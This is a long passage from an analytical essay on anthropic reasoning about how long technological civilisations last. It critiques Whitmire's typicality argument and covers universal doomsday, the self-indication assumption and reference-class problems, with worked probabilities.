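Whitmire leaves two competing explanations out of his calculation. One is that the first technological species on a planet usually survives for as long as the planet is habitable and prevents any others from evolving, which would also make every technological species the first on its planet. He dismisses this explanation because we would then be extremely young compared with most existing technological species, which is improbable under his assumption that we are typical.

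The inference from being first therefore depends on the inference from being early. Suppose we set aside the inference from being early and give equal priors to three hypotheses: technological species usually ruin their biospheres, usually last as long as their planets are habitable, or usually do neither. With $N = 14$, our being first raises the probabilities of ruin and of long survival from 33% to 48% each. We would learn that one of these two opposite futures is likely, but not which one.

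The other explanation is that technology is so unlikely that even a healthy planet rarely produces it twice. Whitmire replies that we should then expect to have appeared near the end of the period available to land animals, but we appeared in the first 4% to 22% of it. He also cites convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve the same trait. Flight has evolved four times, and high general intelligence at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and great apes. But all four are primates, so they are weak evidence about a planet without primates, and only one primate species has built electronic devices.

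His point about timing is weaker than it looks. If technology depends on one improbable step that is equally likely to happen in any year, it is equally likely to appear at any point in the available period. The chance that it appears in the first 22% of that period is 22%, so appearing that early is not surprising. If two such steps are needed, the chance falls to about 5%. We would expect to appear near the end only if several improbable steps were needed.

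The choice of starting date also matters. *The Drake Equation at 60* (2021) describes an argument by Brandon Carter that starts from the formation of the Sun, 4.6 billion years ago. On that account, the oceans will boil away in about 500 million years, so technology appeared after 90% of the available time had passed, as we might expect if it were very unlikely to appear at all. Other researchers have disputed Carter's argument, and it applies only to stars as bright as the Sun.

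Whitmire (2020), in *The Habitability of Large Elliptical Galaxies*, accepts that one or two early steps, perhaps the origin of life and of complex cells, may have been that improbable. Such early steps don't explain why we are first, because complex cells would still exist after our extinction and a successor wouldn't have to evolve them again. An improbable step could explain it only if it came after animals reached land. Our early appearance then counts against this explanation by a factor of 4.6 to 23, making it less likely but still possible.

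### Being early

Whitmire counts something as typical if it falls within the middle 95% of its class, or within about two standard deviations of the average. For our age of 100 years to be typical, at least 2.5% of existing technological species must be younger than us and at least 2.5% must be older.

He first considers ages that roughly follow a bell curve. He sets the mean at our own age of 100 years and assumes a standard deviation of about the same size, so the upper limit is 200 years from now. Ages can't be less than zero but have no fixed maximum, so he doubles the 200 years to 400 to allow for a longer tail of older species. Adding the past century gives a lifetime of roughly 500 years.

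This calculation is only an illustration, and he acknowledges that the true curve can't be normal. A normal curve with these values would give about 16% of species a negative age. The calculation also assumes that our age is close to the average, which is a much stronger assumption than that it falls somewhere in the middle 95%.

If ages are instead spread evenly from zero to some maximum, our age of 100 years is typical only if it is at least 2.5% of that maximum. The maximum can therefore be no more than 4,000 years, the same limit Gott's rule gives. If the maximum were a billion years, only one existing species in ten million would be younger than us, which Whitmire rules out as far too improbable.

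Whitmire stated a prior in the argument from being first but states none here, although this conclusion depends on one just as much. Suppose that species appear at a steady rate, and that either all of them last 500 years or all of them last a million. The probability that a random existing species is no more than 100 years old would be 1/5 in the first case and 1/10,000 in the second. Our age would therefore multiply the odds of the shorter lifetime by 2,000. A prior probability of 0.1% for the shorter lifetime would rise to 67%, and one of 0.001% would rise to 2%.

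*Superhabitable Worlds* (2014) identifies a related problem in the search for inhabited planets. An item drawn at random probably comes from the most numerous category, but astronomers are wrong to reverse this truism and conclude from Earth alone that most inhabited worlds are like Earth, especially as Earth is not a random sample.

Age is also unusual because it necessarily changes over time. Whitmire illustrates the mediocrity principle with someone who has examined only one car, a 1999 Acura, and has to guess what other cars are like. Assuming that its size, power and wheels are typical would work well. A car keeps much the same wheels all its life, but every old car was once new. Likewise, every technological species that reaches a million years was once 100 years old.

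Kipping, Frank and Scharf (2020), in *Contact Inequality*, use our age very differently. They assume that the risk of a civilisation ending is constant, with a mean lifetime of $\tau$, and that all we know about our own lifetime is that it is longer than our present age $A$. The likelihood of that is

$$P(L > A \mid \tau) = e^{-A/\tau}$$

The probability that a civilisation survives for 100 years is about 0.005% if the mean lifetime $\tau$ is 10 years, 37% if it is 100 years, and almost 100% if it is a billion years. On this reasoning, having survived for a century is strong evidence against very short lifetimes but no evidence against very long ones. With the prior that Kipping and colleagues chose to express ignorance, the most probable value of $\tau$ is twice our age, but its expected value is about a third of the maximum they allow. If they allow a billion years, they should expect a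 mean lifetime of over 300 million years.

They get short lifetimes only when they add a typicality assumption. Requiring our age to be the median for all civilisations limits the maximum value of $\tau$ to 9.43 times our age, or 943 years. They consider this limit conservative, because it would mean that there were almost no civilisations a million years old. Our age of about 100 years therefore gives a lower limit on lifetimes if we take it as evidence of survival, and an upper limit if we also assume that we are typical.

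### Why Whitmire rejects the Doomsday argument

Whitmire's conclusion resembles that of the Doomsday argument, but he rejects that argument, much as Greenberg does, because people who don't exist yet can't be in the sample. He points out that the Allies could use serial numbers on captured German tanks to estimate how many tanks existed, but not how many Germany would ever build. Similarly, his own Dell laptop isn't a random choice from all past and future computers, because it could exist only now. Whitmire thinks his argument avoids this problem because his reference class contains only species that already exist.

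Whitmire's argument does differ from the Doomsday argument. Like a census of people's ages on a single day, it needs no list of people still to be born. But his reason for rejecting the Doomsday argument also counts against his own. If you could not have been born in another century because you have particular genes and memories, then humanity could not have evolved around another star either. *Are We Typical?* (2007) describes the "selection fallacy" of reasoning as if a random process had chosen us, without evidence that one did. Whitmire could reply, as Bostrom does, that sampling is only a way of expressing ignorance, but that would allow future humans back into the reference class.

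We can also infer how long people live from a census of ages only if we know something about birth rates. A town may have many young residents because people there die early or because it recently had a baby boom. Ćirković and Balbi (2019), in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, argue that we should not assume that we live at a typical time in cosmic history. They accept such reasoning within a limited period if we have reason to expect fairly uniform conditions. We don't know whether technological species appear at a steady, rising or falling rate.

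### Would only young species ask?

A species can make Whitmire's argument once it knows some astronomy, biology and statistics, so it will probably do so soon after it develops modern technology. A species whose technological era will last 200 years and one whose era will last a billion years would both first make the argument about 100 years in, and both would conclude that they probably had only centuries left. If the age at which we first ask is the same in either case, we can't infer from it which kind of species we are.

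Whitmire noticed in 2017 that the lifetime we predict depends on when we ask. In 1,000 years, he wrote, we would predict a lifetime of less than 5,000 years, and in a million years, less than five million. He replied that this objection matters only if the typical species survives that long, and he estimated that the chance of surviving beyond 500 years is negligible. But this estimate comes from the argument that the objection challenges, so he can't use it to answer the objection.

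Whitmire gave a fuller answer in 2018, arguing that the objection narrows the reference class to young technological species. He says we are certain to be typical of that class because we defined it to fit us, so nothing interesting follows. He prefers to assume that we are also typical of the wider class of technological species of all ages. He accepts that this may be wrong, but considers it the best assumption when there is no evidence against it.

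He supports this with five analogies in which a person or thing is typical of both a narrow class and a wider one. College students aged 18 to 22, for example, are within the middle 95% of all human ages. If people's ages were spread evenly from 0 to 80, the middle 95% would run from 2 to 78, which includes 14 of the 16 years that he counts as childhood. The other analogies involve adolescents, the residents of an isolated town, and the Sun. He admits that he chose cases that work, and that infants would not have worked.

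A student can tell that her age is not unusual because she knows how long people live. A one-month-old baby who didn't know this and used the calculation that gives 4,000 years for civilisations would conclude that nobody lives longer than 40 months. We don't know whether a 100-year-old technological species is more like the student or the baby, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. Whitmire asks whether our age is typical of the wider class and answers, "The fundamental assumption of Paper I is – yes!" This only restates his assumption. He does show that the objection doesn't prove the assumption false, but he gives doubters no new reason to accept it.

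Whitmire's defence of the wide class draws on a debate in cosmology. Vilenkin (2011), in *The Principle of Mediocrity*, argues that assuming you are typical is a good way to bet. He imagines a meeting where each guest wears a hat they can't see, and 80% of the hats are white. If everyone bets that their hat is white, 80% of them win, compared with 50% if they tossed coins. *Prediction and explanation in the multiverse* (2007) recommends the same policy even for classes much wider than our full evidence would pick out. *Are We Typical?* argues the opposite, that we should use all our data unless we can show that leaving some out makes no difference.

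We can't see the ages of other technological species the way Vilenkin's guests can see one another's hats. Imagine that every technological species, on reaching the age of 100, bets that it will be gone by 500. Most will win if technological species usually die young and lose if they usually last a million years, so we can't recommend the bet without knowing which is true. Vilenkin also says that you should narrow your reference class when you know more, so a woman who sees that most women are wearing black hats should bet on black. We know our age, so by this advice we should compare ourselves with other species at age 100, but we have no record of what happened to them.

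The objection loses force if old species continue to wonder how long they will last. *Odds for an enlightened rather than barren future* (2016) considers a reference class of moments at which individuals question their fate, and reports roughly the same results as when it counts species or individuals. Suppose that every technological species lasts a million years and asks the question equally often throughout. Only one in 5,000 of these moments would then fall in a species' first 200 years, so it would be surprising to find ourselves there. It would not be surprising if species asked only in their second century. A species that had survived for a million years would probably have much better evidence about its prospects than its age, and might no longer use arguments like Whitmire's.

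Azhar (2015) treats typicality more carefully in *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology*. He pairs each theory with an assumption about how typical we are, compares the probabilities of the pairs given the evidence, and infers our typicality from the most probable pair. In our case, we would compare "most species die young and we are typical" with "most species live long and we are unusually young". Azhar finds that, for a given theory, assuming typicality makes our observations more likely. That would favour the first pair, but the second could still be more probable if its prior were high enough.

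Whitmire's later work on galaxies shows how useful independent evidence is. Some astronomers had calculated that large elliptical galaxies have up to 10,000 times as many habitable planets as the Milky Way. He estimated that a random technological species would then have only about a 1% chance of living in a disk galaxy like ours. To avoid concluding that we are unusual, he proposed that radiation from quasars and exploding stars had sterilised the elliptical galaxies long ago. Astronomers can investigate that proposal without assuming anything about typicality, but we can't yet investigate the lifetimes of other technological species in the same way.

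### The billion-year minority

Whitmire argues that the average lifetime $L$ of technological species may be long even if the typical one is short. In his example, 99% of species last 100 years and 1% last a billion years. Wright and colleagues likewise suggest that a few very long-lived societies may account for most of the average. But Whitmire's example conflicts with his own rule about typicality.

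With one new species every ten years, as his figures imply, the numbers of each kind that exist at any moment are:

$$\text{short-lived: } 0.1 \times 0.99 \times 100 \approx 10$$

$$\text{long-lived: } 0.1 \times 0.01 \times 10^9 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

Although 99% of the species that ever appear are short-lived, nearly all the species that exist at any moment are long-lived. Kipping and colleagues compare this to an old forest, where trees that live for more than 1,000 years might be 1% of all the trees that ever grow but 10% of those standing when you visit. *Relative Likelihood of Success in the Searches for Primitive versus Intelligent Extraterrestrial* (2018) considers a milder case, in which 1% of technological species last about 100 million years and the rest less than 10,000. Even then, at least 99% of the species in existence would be long-lived.

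Whitmire's reference class consists of existing technological species. In his example, most of them would be hundreds of millions of years old, and only about one in 100,000 would be younger than us, but his rule requires at least one in 40. He rejected a uniform spread of ages up to a billion years because it made us far too unusual, and he should reject this example for the same reason.

Changing the numbers slightly would not help. If species appear at a steady rate, those younger than 100 years can't outnumber those that appeared in the past 100 years. Their share of all existing species is therefore at most $100/L$, however lifetimes vary. For that share to be at least one in 40,

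$$\frac{100}{L} \geq \frac{1}{40}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L \leq 4{,}000 \text{ years}$$

If one new technological species appeared every ten years, the Galaxy could have no more than 400 at a time, compared with the million in Whitmire's example. If every species lasted either 100 years or a billion years, no more than about four in a million could last a billion. So if we accept Whitmire's typicality assumption, it limits the average lifetime as well as the typical one, and he was wrong to allow for 1% of species being long-lived.

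He could keep the example by changing the reference class to all technological species that ever exist, since 99% of those would be short-lived. But that class includes species that haven't evolved yet, and he rejects the Doomsday argument because it relies on people who haven't been born.

The limit on $L$ also assumes a steady population. *NASA and the Search for Technosignatures* (2018) describes a "bottleneck" model in which many civilisations end early and others last almost indefinitely, so the long-lived ones accumulate. If they had begun to accumulate recently, there might still be few of them. With the numbers in Whitmire's example, however, species younger than us would fall below 2.5% of the total after only about 390,000 years. Ćirković and Balbi cite an estimate that Earth-like planets began to form more than nine billion years ago. For the share of younger species to still be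 above 2.5%, the Galaxy's first technological species would have had to appear within the last 0.005% of that time, which would make the present a very unusual moment.

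## What changes if there are many civilisations

Leslie's version of the Doomsday argument compares a small human race with a large one and leaves out all other civilisations. If the universe contains many civilisations, and we could have been anyone in any of them, our birth rank is evidence about civilisations in general rather than ours in particular, and it suggests that few of them last long. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006) named this conclusion "universal doomsday" in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*.

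### Why our own case drops out

If one road has 10 houses and another has 1,000, a house picked at random from all 1,010 is almost certainly on the longer road. But if you then learn that it is the seventh house from the north end, the two roads become equally likely, because each has exactly one seventh house. *Too Soon for Doom Gloom?* (Kopf, Krtouš and Page, 1994) used an analogy of this kind to explain what is missing from the Doomsday argument.

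In Bostrom's example, a short-lived civilisation has 200 billion members and a long-lived one has 200 trillion. Suppose the two kinds are equally common. A randomly chosen person almost certainly belongs to a long-lived civilisation, because those have 1,000 times as many members. But we also know that we are among the first 200 billion members of ours. Every civilisation of either kind has exactly 200 billion such people, so there is an even chance that ours is long-lived. If 95% of civilisations were long-lived, the chance would be 95%, whereas the usual Doomsday argument reduces a 95% prior for a long-lived civilisation to 1.9%.

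Knobe and colleagues think there are infinitely many civilisations. They rely on inflation, the theory that the early universe expanded extremely fast. In most versions, this expansion never stops everywhere, so it produces infinite space. The cancellation requires far fewer civilisations. Suppose each civilisation independently has a 50% chance of being long-lived, and long-lived ones have 1,000 times as many members. The chance that ours is long-lived is 0.1% if we are alone, 31% if there are ten civilisations, and almost 50% if there are hundreds.

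### From our civilisation to all of them

So far we have assumed that we know what share of civilisations is long-lived. We don't, and our early birth rank is evidence about it. Let $f$ be that share, and suppose that a long-lived civilisation has $R$ times as many members as a short-lived one. If we count the membership of a short-lived civilisation as one unit, the average civilisation has $1 + f(R-1)$ units, and one of those units consists of early members like us. The probability that a random person is early is therefore

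$$P(\text{early} \mid f) = \frac{1}{1 + f(R-1)}$$

With $R = 1{,}000$, about 9% of all people are early if 1% of civilisations are long-lived, but only 0.2% are early if half of civilisations are long-lived. Finding ourselves early therefore favours small values of $f$.

Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, calculated how much difference this makes. They started with a uniform prior, which makes every value of $f$ from 0 to 1 equally probable and gives our civilisation a 50% chance of being long-lived. For any particular $f$, the chance that ours is long-lived is simply $f$, because our own case drops out. The updated chance is therefore the average of $f$, weighted by the likelihood:

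$$P(\text{long-lived} \mid \text{early}) = \frac{\displaystyle\int_0^1 \frac{f}{1+f(R-1)}\,df}{\displaystyle\int_0^1 \frac{1}{1+f(R-1)}\,df} = \frac{1}{\ln R} - \frac{1}{R-1}$$

The lower integral is $\ln R/(R-1)$ and the upper one is $1/(R-1) - \ln R/(R-1)^2$. Our chance falls from 50% to about 14% for $R = 1{,}000$, and to about 7% for $R = 1{,}000{,}000$, matching the paper's figure. The original Doomsday argument, starting from the same 50%, would give 0.1% and 0.0001% respectively. The universal version is milder because it depends on the logarithm of $R$, so making long-lived civilisations another 1,000 times larger only halves our chance.

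Knobe and colleagues had reached the much bleaker conclusion that almost all civilisations are short-lived, unless we had previously thought this extremely unlikely. Gerig (2012), in *The Doomsday Argument in Many Worlds*, found a slip in their derivation, which used the same symbol for the fate of a random civilisation and the fate of ours. He recovered their result by comparing only two theories, one on which all civilisations are short-lived and one on which all are long-lived. But if every civilisation shares the same fate, adding more of them makes no difference, and the original Doomsday argument applies in full.

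Gerig and colleagues also considered civilisations that have to survive several independent threats. They gave the share that survives each threat its own uniform prior. Their formulas give these chances that our civilisation is long-lived:

| Prior | Before updating | $R$ = 1,000 | $R$ = 1 million | $R$ = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threat (uniform prior on $f$) | 50% | 14% | 7.2% | 4.8% |
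| Two threats | 25% | 3.8% | 1.0% | 0.46% |
| Five threats | 3.1% | 0.33% | 0.02% | 0.003% |
| All civilisations share one fate | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.0000001% |

They then supposed that half of civilisations survive each threat but that nobody knows how many threats there are. Two priors over the number of threats both start with a survival chance of roughly 40% (the paper prints 80%, but its formula gives 40%). Under the first, the probability of large numbers of threats falls as fast as the tail of a bell curve, and for $R$ = 1 billion the survival chance drops to 2% or 3%. Under the second, each higher number of threats is only a quarter less probable than the one before, and for the same $R$ the chance drops to about four in a million.

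The difference comes from scenarios that seemed too improbable to matter. Suppose you think there is one chance in a million that only a billionth of civilisations survive. If long-lived civilisations are large enough, that small possibility alone limits our chance of survival to at most one in a thousand, because a far larger share of people in such a universe would live early, as we do. Nobody knows enough about the threats other civilisations face to confirm or exclude such scenarios, so none of these figures is a forecast.

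The universal argument also raises the probability only of dangers that threaten civilisations in general. Knobe and colleagues give the example of asteroids. An asteroid on course for Earth threatens only us, so the argument gives us no reason to raise astronomers' estimate of that risk. But our being early does make it more probable that planetary systems usually form with many more asteroids than we have detected, because that would put all civilisations in greater danger. For the same reason, Knobe and colleagues would worry less about whether a particular nearby star will explode than about whether exploding stars in general are deadlier than we believe.

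The physicist Ken Olum, who co-wrote both papers on universal doomsday, has asked whether anthropic reasoning conflicts with what we see. In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* (2004), he estimated that a civilisation spread across its galaxy might occupy a billion planets with ten billion people on each, a billion times our present population. Even if 90% of existing civilisations were small, only about one person in a hundred million would live in a small one, yet we do. He concluded that either almost no civilisations grow large or something is wrong with the way we apply anthropic reasoning.

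The universal doomsday argument supports the idea that almost no civilisations grow large, but it doesn't show what stops them. Olum found it hard to imagine that only one in a billion succeeds. His best suggestion was a series of about nine obstacles, each of which stops 90% of the civilisations that reach it. These might include nuclear war, nanotechnology and a lack of interest in colonising other planets. He admitted that this explanation was "somewhat of a stretch".

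### Counting people who might have existed

All these results assume that we are a random draw from the people who actually exist. The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that we should give more weight to theories on which more people exist. The average civilisation has $1 + f(R-1)$ units of members, so SIA multiplies the prior for each $f$ by that amount, and the likelihood then divides by the same amount:

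$$P(f \mid \text{early}) \propto P(f) \times \big[1+f(R-1)\big] \times \frac{1}{1+f(R-1)} = P(f)$$

Our chance of being in a long-lived civilisation goes back to the prior of 50%. SIA cancels the original Doomsday argument in the same way. A human race 1,000 times as large gets 1,000 times as much weight, but any particular birth rank in it is 1,000 times less probable. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology* credits the philosopher Dennis Dieks with first suggesting this reply, in 1992. Kopf and colleagues showed that the cancellation is exact.

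The dispute is over whether to treat people who might have existed in the same way as people who do, not over the arithmetic. In the earlier example, the houses on both roads existed. If a builder had tossed a coin and built only one of the roads, it would be less obvious that the longer road deserved extra weight.

Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, uses a thought experiment. You are one of a large pool of volunteers. The experimenter tosses a coin and puts 10 volunteers in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or 1,000 if it lands tails. You find yourself in room 7. If she chose volunteers at random, being chosen favours tails by 100 to 1, and your low room number favours heads by the same factor, so the odds are even. But if she had promised to include you however the coin landed, being chosen is no evidence about the coin, and your room number makes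 heads 99% probable. The Doomsday argument treats our existence like the selection of the volunteer who was promised a place, whereas the self-indication assumption (SIA) treats it like the selection of a volunteer at random.

Olum thinks random choice is the better comparison because everyone in the rooms can then reason the same way. If the experimenter made promises, she could have made them to at most ten people, so at least 990 of those present after tails would have to reason differently. Nobody has shown that our existence, unlike other people's, was guaranteed.

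He also finds it strange that, without SIA, our prospects depend on civilisations too far away to affect us. In the earlier example, adding distant civilisations raised the chance that ours is long-lived from 0.1% to almost 50%, even though their fates were independent of ours. With SIA, the chance is 50% however many civilisations there are. Distant cases can be informative without affecting us, as one airline's crash record may be for another's passengers, but in this example we learned only that the other civilisations existed, not how they fared.

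Another of Olum's cases, adapted from Bostrom, concerns a nearby star that has a 90% chance of exploding and seriously damaging Earth without killing everyone. Suppose humanity firmly resolves to colonise space if the star explodes and to stay on Earth otherwise. An explosion would then lead to a vast future population, which would make us extraordinarily early among all humans. By the Doomsday argument, our resolution makes the explosion improbable, even if it has already happened and its light hasn't reached us yet. Bostrom argues that this is less absurd than it sounds, but Olum considers it a good reason to reject the reasoning behind it.

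Leslie had already rejected the appeal to possible people because he thought it wrong to treat ourselves as if we had once been "immaterial souls harbouring hopes of becoming embodied". His own argument, however, requires us to imagine that we could have been born at any place in human history, which is not obviously less fanciful. Ćirković (2004), in *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, objects that there is no compelling evidence for SIA except that it cancels the Doomsday argument. Olum's point about symmetry gives SIA some independent support, since it would apply to the volunteers even if nobody had thought of the Doomsday argument. Gerig and colleagues could not agree about SIA and calculated their results assuming it is false.

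### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a story set in the year 2100. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe down to two, which the evidence supports equally. One implies that there are a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies that there are a trillion times as many. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them not to bother. He says the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely to be true simply because it has more observers, which is what SIA appears to imply.

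Infinite universes make the problem worse. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) quotes Dieks's remark that, under such a rule, the infinity of the universe "would become certain a priori". Brewer and colleagues criticise a similar result for the origin of life. It comes from a rule that also favours theories with more observers, proposed in Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). In their example, Alice, who has spent her life in a cell, starts with a prior spread evenly over orders of magnitude of the chance that life arises on a suitable planet. Her existence alone makes her 99.9% sure that this chance is greater than one in 1,000, which they think is far too much to learn from it. Neal acknowledged that his rule seems vulnerable to Bostrom's objection.

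Olum is willing to accept that the philosopher is right. If both universes existed, one a trillion times larger than the other, we would almost certainly be in the larger one, and he thinks the same reasoning should apply when only one exists. *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning* (2020) argues that the philosopher's conclusion may be reasonable or embarrassing, depending on how we set up the case.

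Olum adds that theories involving enormous numbers may deserve lower priors. If a stranger offers you $10 tomorrow for $1 today and you refuse, you presumably think there is less than a 10% chance that he will pay. If you would still refuse an offer of $10 million, you must think the chance is less than one in ten million, so your trust has to fall at least as fast as the offer grows. If the prior for a theory likewise falls in proportion to the number of observers it predicts, the philosopher's advantage disappears.

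This reply could bring back the Doomsday argument. If we also lowered the prior for a long human future in proportion to the number of people in it, SIA would only cancel that reduction, and our birth rank would then count against a long future. Olum therefore needs a reason to penalise vast universes but not vast human futures.

Gerig shows that people who reject SIA can be presumptuous too. In his version, we discover that an extinct alien civilisation once ruled the Galaxy, and the evidence favours neither of two theories about its size. On one theory it had a trillion trillion members, and on the other it had a trillion times as many. A philosopher who reasons as if she were randomly drawn from all actual humans and aliens will conclude that the smaller number is about a trillion times more likely, because her being human would then be less surprising. If she accepted SIA, she would have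 no preference. The two stories suggest that Bostrom's objection is a poor reason for choosing one rule over the other, though they don't show that either rule is correct.

Gerig also argues that if the number of possible people is finite, SIA gives a reason to favour universes with more observers only up to a point. In a universe so large that it contains almost every possible person, you would almost certainly exist, and making it larger would hardly change that. Someone who accepts SIA would then have no strong reason to prefer the larger of two such universes.

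But this defence of SIA also removes its protection against universal doomsday. If you would almost certainly exist whether civilisations are short-lived or long-lived, your existence no longer favours long-lived ones, and nothing offsets the evidence from your birth rank. Gerig illustrates this with four equally probable theories, on which there is either one civilisation or a vast number, and each civilisation has either 10 members or a million. If you find that you are the seventh member of your civilisation, the probability of the theory with many small civilisations becomes 99.999%.

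Gerig acknowledges that this fails if the people who exist are always far fewer than the people who could. He estimates that there are $2^{10^{15}}$ possible people, a number with about 300 trillion digits, based on the possible connections in a human brain. He also has to assume that you are a random one of your duplicates, which is as open to dispute as the other sampling assumptions. Still, the infinite universe that Knobe and colleagues describe would contain enough people, so their readers need to say why Gerig is wrong if they rely on SIA to remove universal doomsday.

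### One age, two answers

An example that uses our civilisation's age instead of population figures shows the effect of SIA more clearly. It counts each existing civilisation once, as Whitmire does, and assumes that civilisations appear at a steady rate and face a constant risk of ending, so their lifetimes follow an exponential distribution with some mean $L$. The prior for $L$ is log-uniform, meaning it is spread evenly over orders of magnitude, from 100 years to a billion years. Five of those seven orders of magnitude lie above 10,000 years, so the prior probability that $L$ exceeds 10,000 years is 5/7, or 71%.

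If we are a random existing civilisation, the likelihood of our age of 100 years is

$$p(100 \mid L) = \frac{1}{L}\,e^{-100/L}$$

The log-uniform prior is proportional to $1/L$, so the posterior is proportional to $e^{-100/L}/L^2$. SIA multiplies this by the number of civilisations that exist at any one time. That number is proportional to $L$ when civilisations appear at a steady rate, so the posterior becomes proportional to $e^{-100/L}/L$. Adding up these posteriors over the range of $L$ gives:

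| | Random existing civilisation | With SIA added |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that $L$ exceeds 10,000 years | 1.6% | 75% |
| Median estimate of $L$ | about 260 years | about 470,000 years |
| Chance that our civilisation lasts another 1,000 years | 14% | 86% |

Both columns use the same age, the same prior and the same model of how civilisations end. The only difference is the sampling rule.

Suppose a new civilisation appears every ten years. If $L$ is 1,000 years, about 100 civilisations exist at any time, and about ten of them are less than 100 years old. If $L$ is a million years, about 100,000 exist, but still only about ten are that young. Someone who treats ours as a random existing civilisation looks at the share that are as young as ours, which is about 10% in the first case and 0.01% in the second. Someone who also accepts SIA looks at the number that are as young as ours, which is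 about ten in both cases.

SIA doesn't return exactly the prior of 71%, because the survival likelihood that Kipping and colleagues used, $e^{-100/L}$, remains. The reasoning also partly resembles the Presumptuous Philosopher. Before taking our age into account, someone who accepted SIA would be 99.999% sure that $L$ exceeds 10,000 years, because more civilisations exist at any one time if they last longer. Learning that our civilisation is only 100 years old lowers this to 75%.

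The 75% figure also depends heavily on the longest mean lifetime we allow. If the upper limit on $L$ is a million years instead of a billion, the chance that $L$ exceeds 10,000 years falls to 55% with SIA but stays at 1.6% without it. With SIA, our age rules out little except very short lifetimes, so almost everything else we believe about $L$ comes from the prior.

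## Who counts as being like us

The self-sampling assumption leaves the choice of reference class open. Most birth-rank calculations have used all humans as the class. With a different class, the same reasoning can give a forecast of millennia instead of decades.

### How the forecast moves with the class

By Gott's rule, a class that has had $r$ members so far has a chance of $r/(r+x)$ of having at least $x$ more. This table applies the rule to several classes, assuming 150 million births a year and a steady population of 8 billion:

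| Class | Members so far | Median time left | Chance of another 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| People born since 1945 | 10 billion | 67 years | 6% |
| Years of human experience | 1.1 trillion | 140 years | 12% |
| *Homo sapiens*, low count | 60 billion | 400 years | 29% |
| *Homo sapiens*, high count | 109 billion | 730 years | 42% |
| The genus *Homo* | 300 billion | 2,000 years | 67% |

The two counts for *Homo sapiens* differ partly because people disagree about which of our ancestors were human. The figure for the genus *Homo*, which includes extinct relatives such as the Neanderthals, is invented for illustration. The years-of-experience row counts each year of a person's life as a separate member, a coarse version of what philosophers call observer-moments. *The Noonday Argument*, by the astronomer Brian Lacki, cites the estimate used in this row, that life expectancy has averaged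 about ten years over human history. The row's forecast is short because today's large population adds experience far faster than earlier ones did.

In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, the statistician Radford Neal considers this dependence on the choice of reference class the biggest problem with the Doomsday argument. Suppose you think it equally likely that 100 billion or 100 trillion humans will ever live. Your birth rank then makes the odds 1,000 to 1 against the larger number. If archaeologists discovered that an extra 100 billion people had lived in ancient China, you would have to raise the smaller total to about 200 billion, and the odds would fall to 500 to 1. Neal doubts that Chinese archaeology should affect anyone's view of our chances of colonising the Galaxy. He also wonders whether the forecast should change if apes turn out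 to be clever enough to count.

Changing the reference class can reverse the Doomsday argument's conclusion. Neal suggests counting intellectual communities instead of individuals, since people discuss the argument together. Many such communities existed in the past, and modern communications have merged them into one. A collapse of civilisation would create many again, whereas a civilisation able to colonise the Galaxy would probably stay in touch and remain one community. Counted this way, colonisation adds few members to the class, so the argument raises the probability of colonisation.

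Bostrom compares choosing a reference class to choosing a prior, which many statisticians are content to leave to individual judgement. Neal replies that a prior expresses a belief about the world, while deciding who counts as human is at most an ethical judgement and shouldn't change anyone's estimate of a fact.

### Very narrow and very wide classes

Suppose that, on some hypothesis, $|C|$ observers belong to your class and $|D|$ of them have exactly your evidence. Under the self-sampling assumption, the likelihood of your evidence is $|D|/|C|$. If you narrow the class until it contains only observers with exactly your evidence, this fraction is 1 on every hypothesis. You are then certain to be typical, but your evidence doesn't favour any hypothesis over another. Whitmire was right to say this about the narrow class of young technological species, but that didn't justify his preference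 for the wide class.

A reference class that contains only observers with exactly your memories makes ordinary evidence useless. Suppose astronomers on a billion planets do the same experiment, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of a wildly wrong result. There is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets such a result. If your class contains only observers who saw the result you saw, the likelihood of seeing it is 1 whether it is right or wrong, so you can't learn from your own experiment. Bostrom used a similar problem to argue for the self-sampling assumption. To solve it, the class must include at least some observers whose memories differ from yours.

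Wide classes bring back the absurd conclusion that you are the only person in existence. Suppose you begin by giving it a probability of one in a billion. If other people are real, there have been about 100 billion of them, and the chance that a random one would be you is one in 100 billion. If you are alone, the chance is 1. The probability that you are alone is therefore

$$\frac{10^{-9}}{10^{-9} + 10^{-11}} \approx 99\%$$

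Lacki points out that almost any reference class gives this kind of result, whether it contains all possible observers or only the humans alive now. The only exceptions are classes about as narrow as yourself at this instant, which have no evidential power anyway. Most people would conclude that something is wrong with the reasoning.

### Using several classes at once

Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, argues that having many reference classes is harmless. He ranks people by the latitude of their birthplace, starting from the South Pole. He was born at about 56°N, and he imagines knowing nothing about what lies further north. He could compare himself with everyone on Earth, or with Europeans, Britons, Scots or people born in the same hospital. In each class, he says, the number of people born south of him is a reasonable estimate of the number born north of him. The estimates don't conflict,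 because each one counts a different group of people.

He argues that it is a mistake to choose a class because one of its edges is close to you. Relatively few people have been born since the invention of nuclear weapons, but that doesn't mean the end is near. We can see only past landmarks, so we notice the classes we have recently entered and never the ones we narrowly missed. His example of a landmark we might narrowly miss is the arrival of strong AI. This is a good reason to discard the class of people born since 1945.

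But Simpson's example shows that carefully chosen classes can still conflict. Everyone in Britain born north of 56°N was born in Scotland, so the British and Scottish classes have the same members to his north. The British class has about 60 million more people to his south, because it includes England and Wales. His method therefore gives two very different estimates of the number of people to his north, and the British one is far too high, since fewer than six million people live in Scotland.

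The same thing happens with *Homo sapiens* and the genus *Homo*. Every other species in the genus is extinct, so unless a new one evolves, the future members of both classes are the same people. We can't expect both 109 billion and 300 billion of them. Neither class's boundary was chosen for being close to us, so we can't use Simpson's rule to choose between them.

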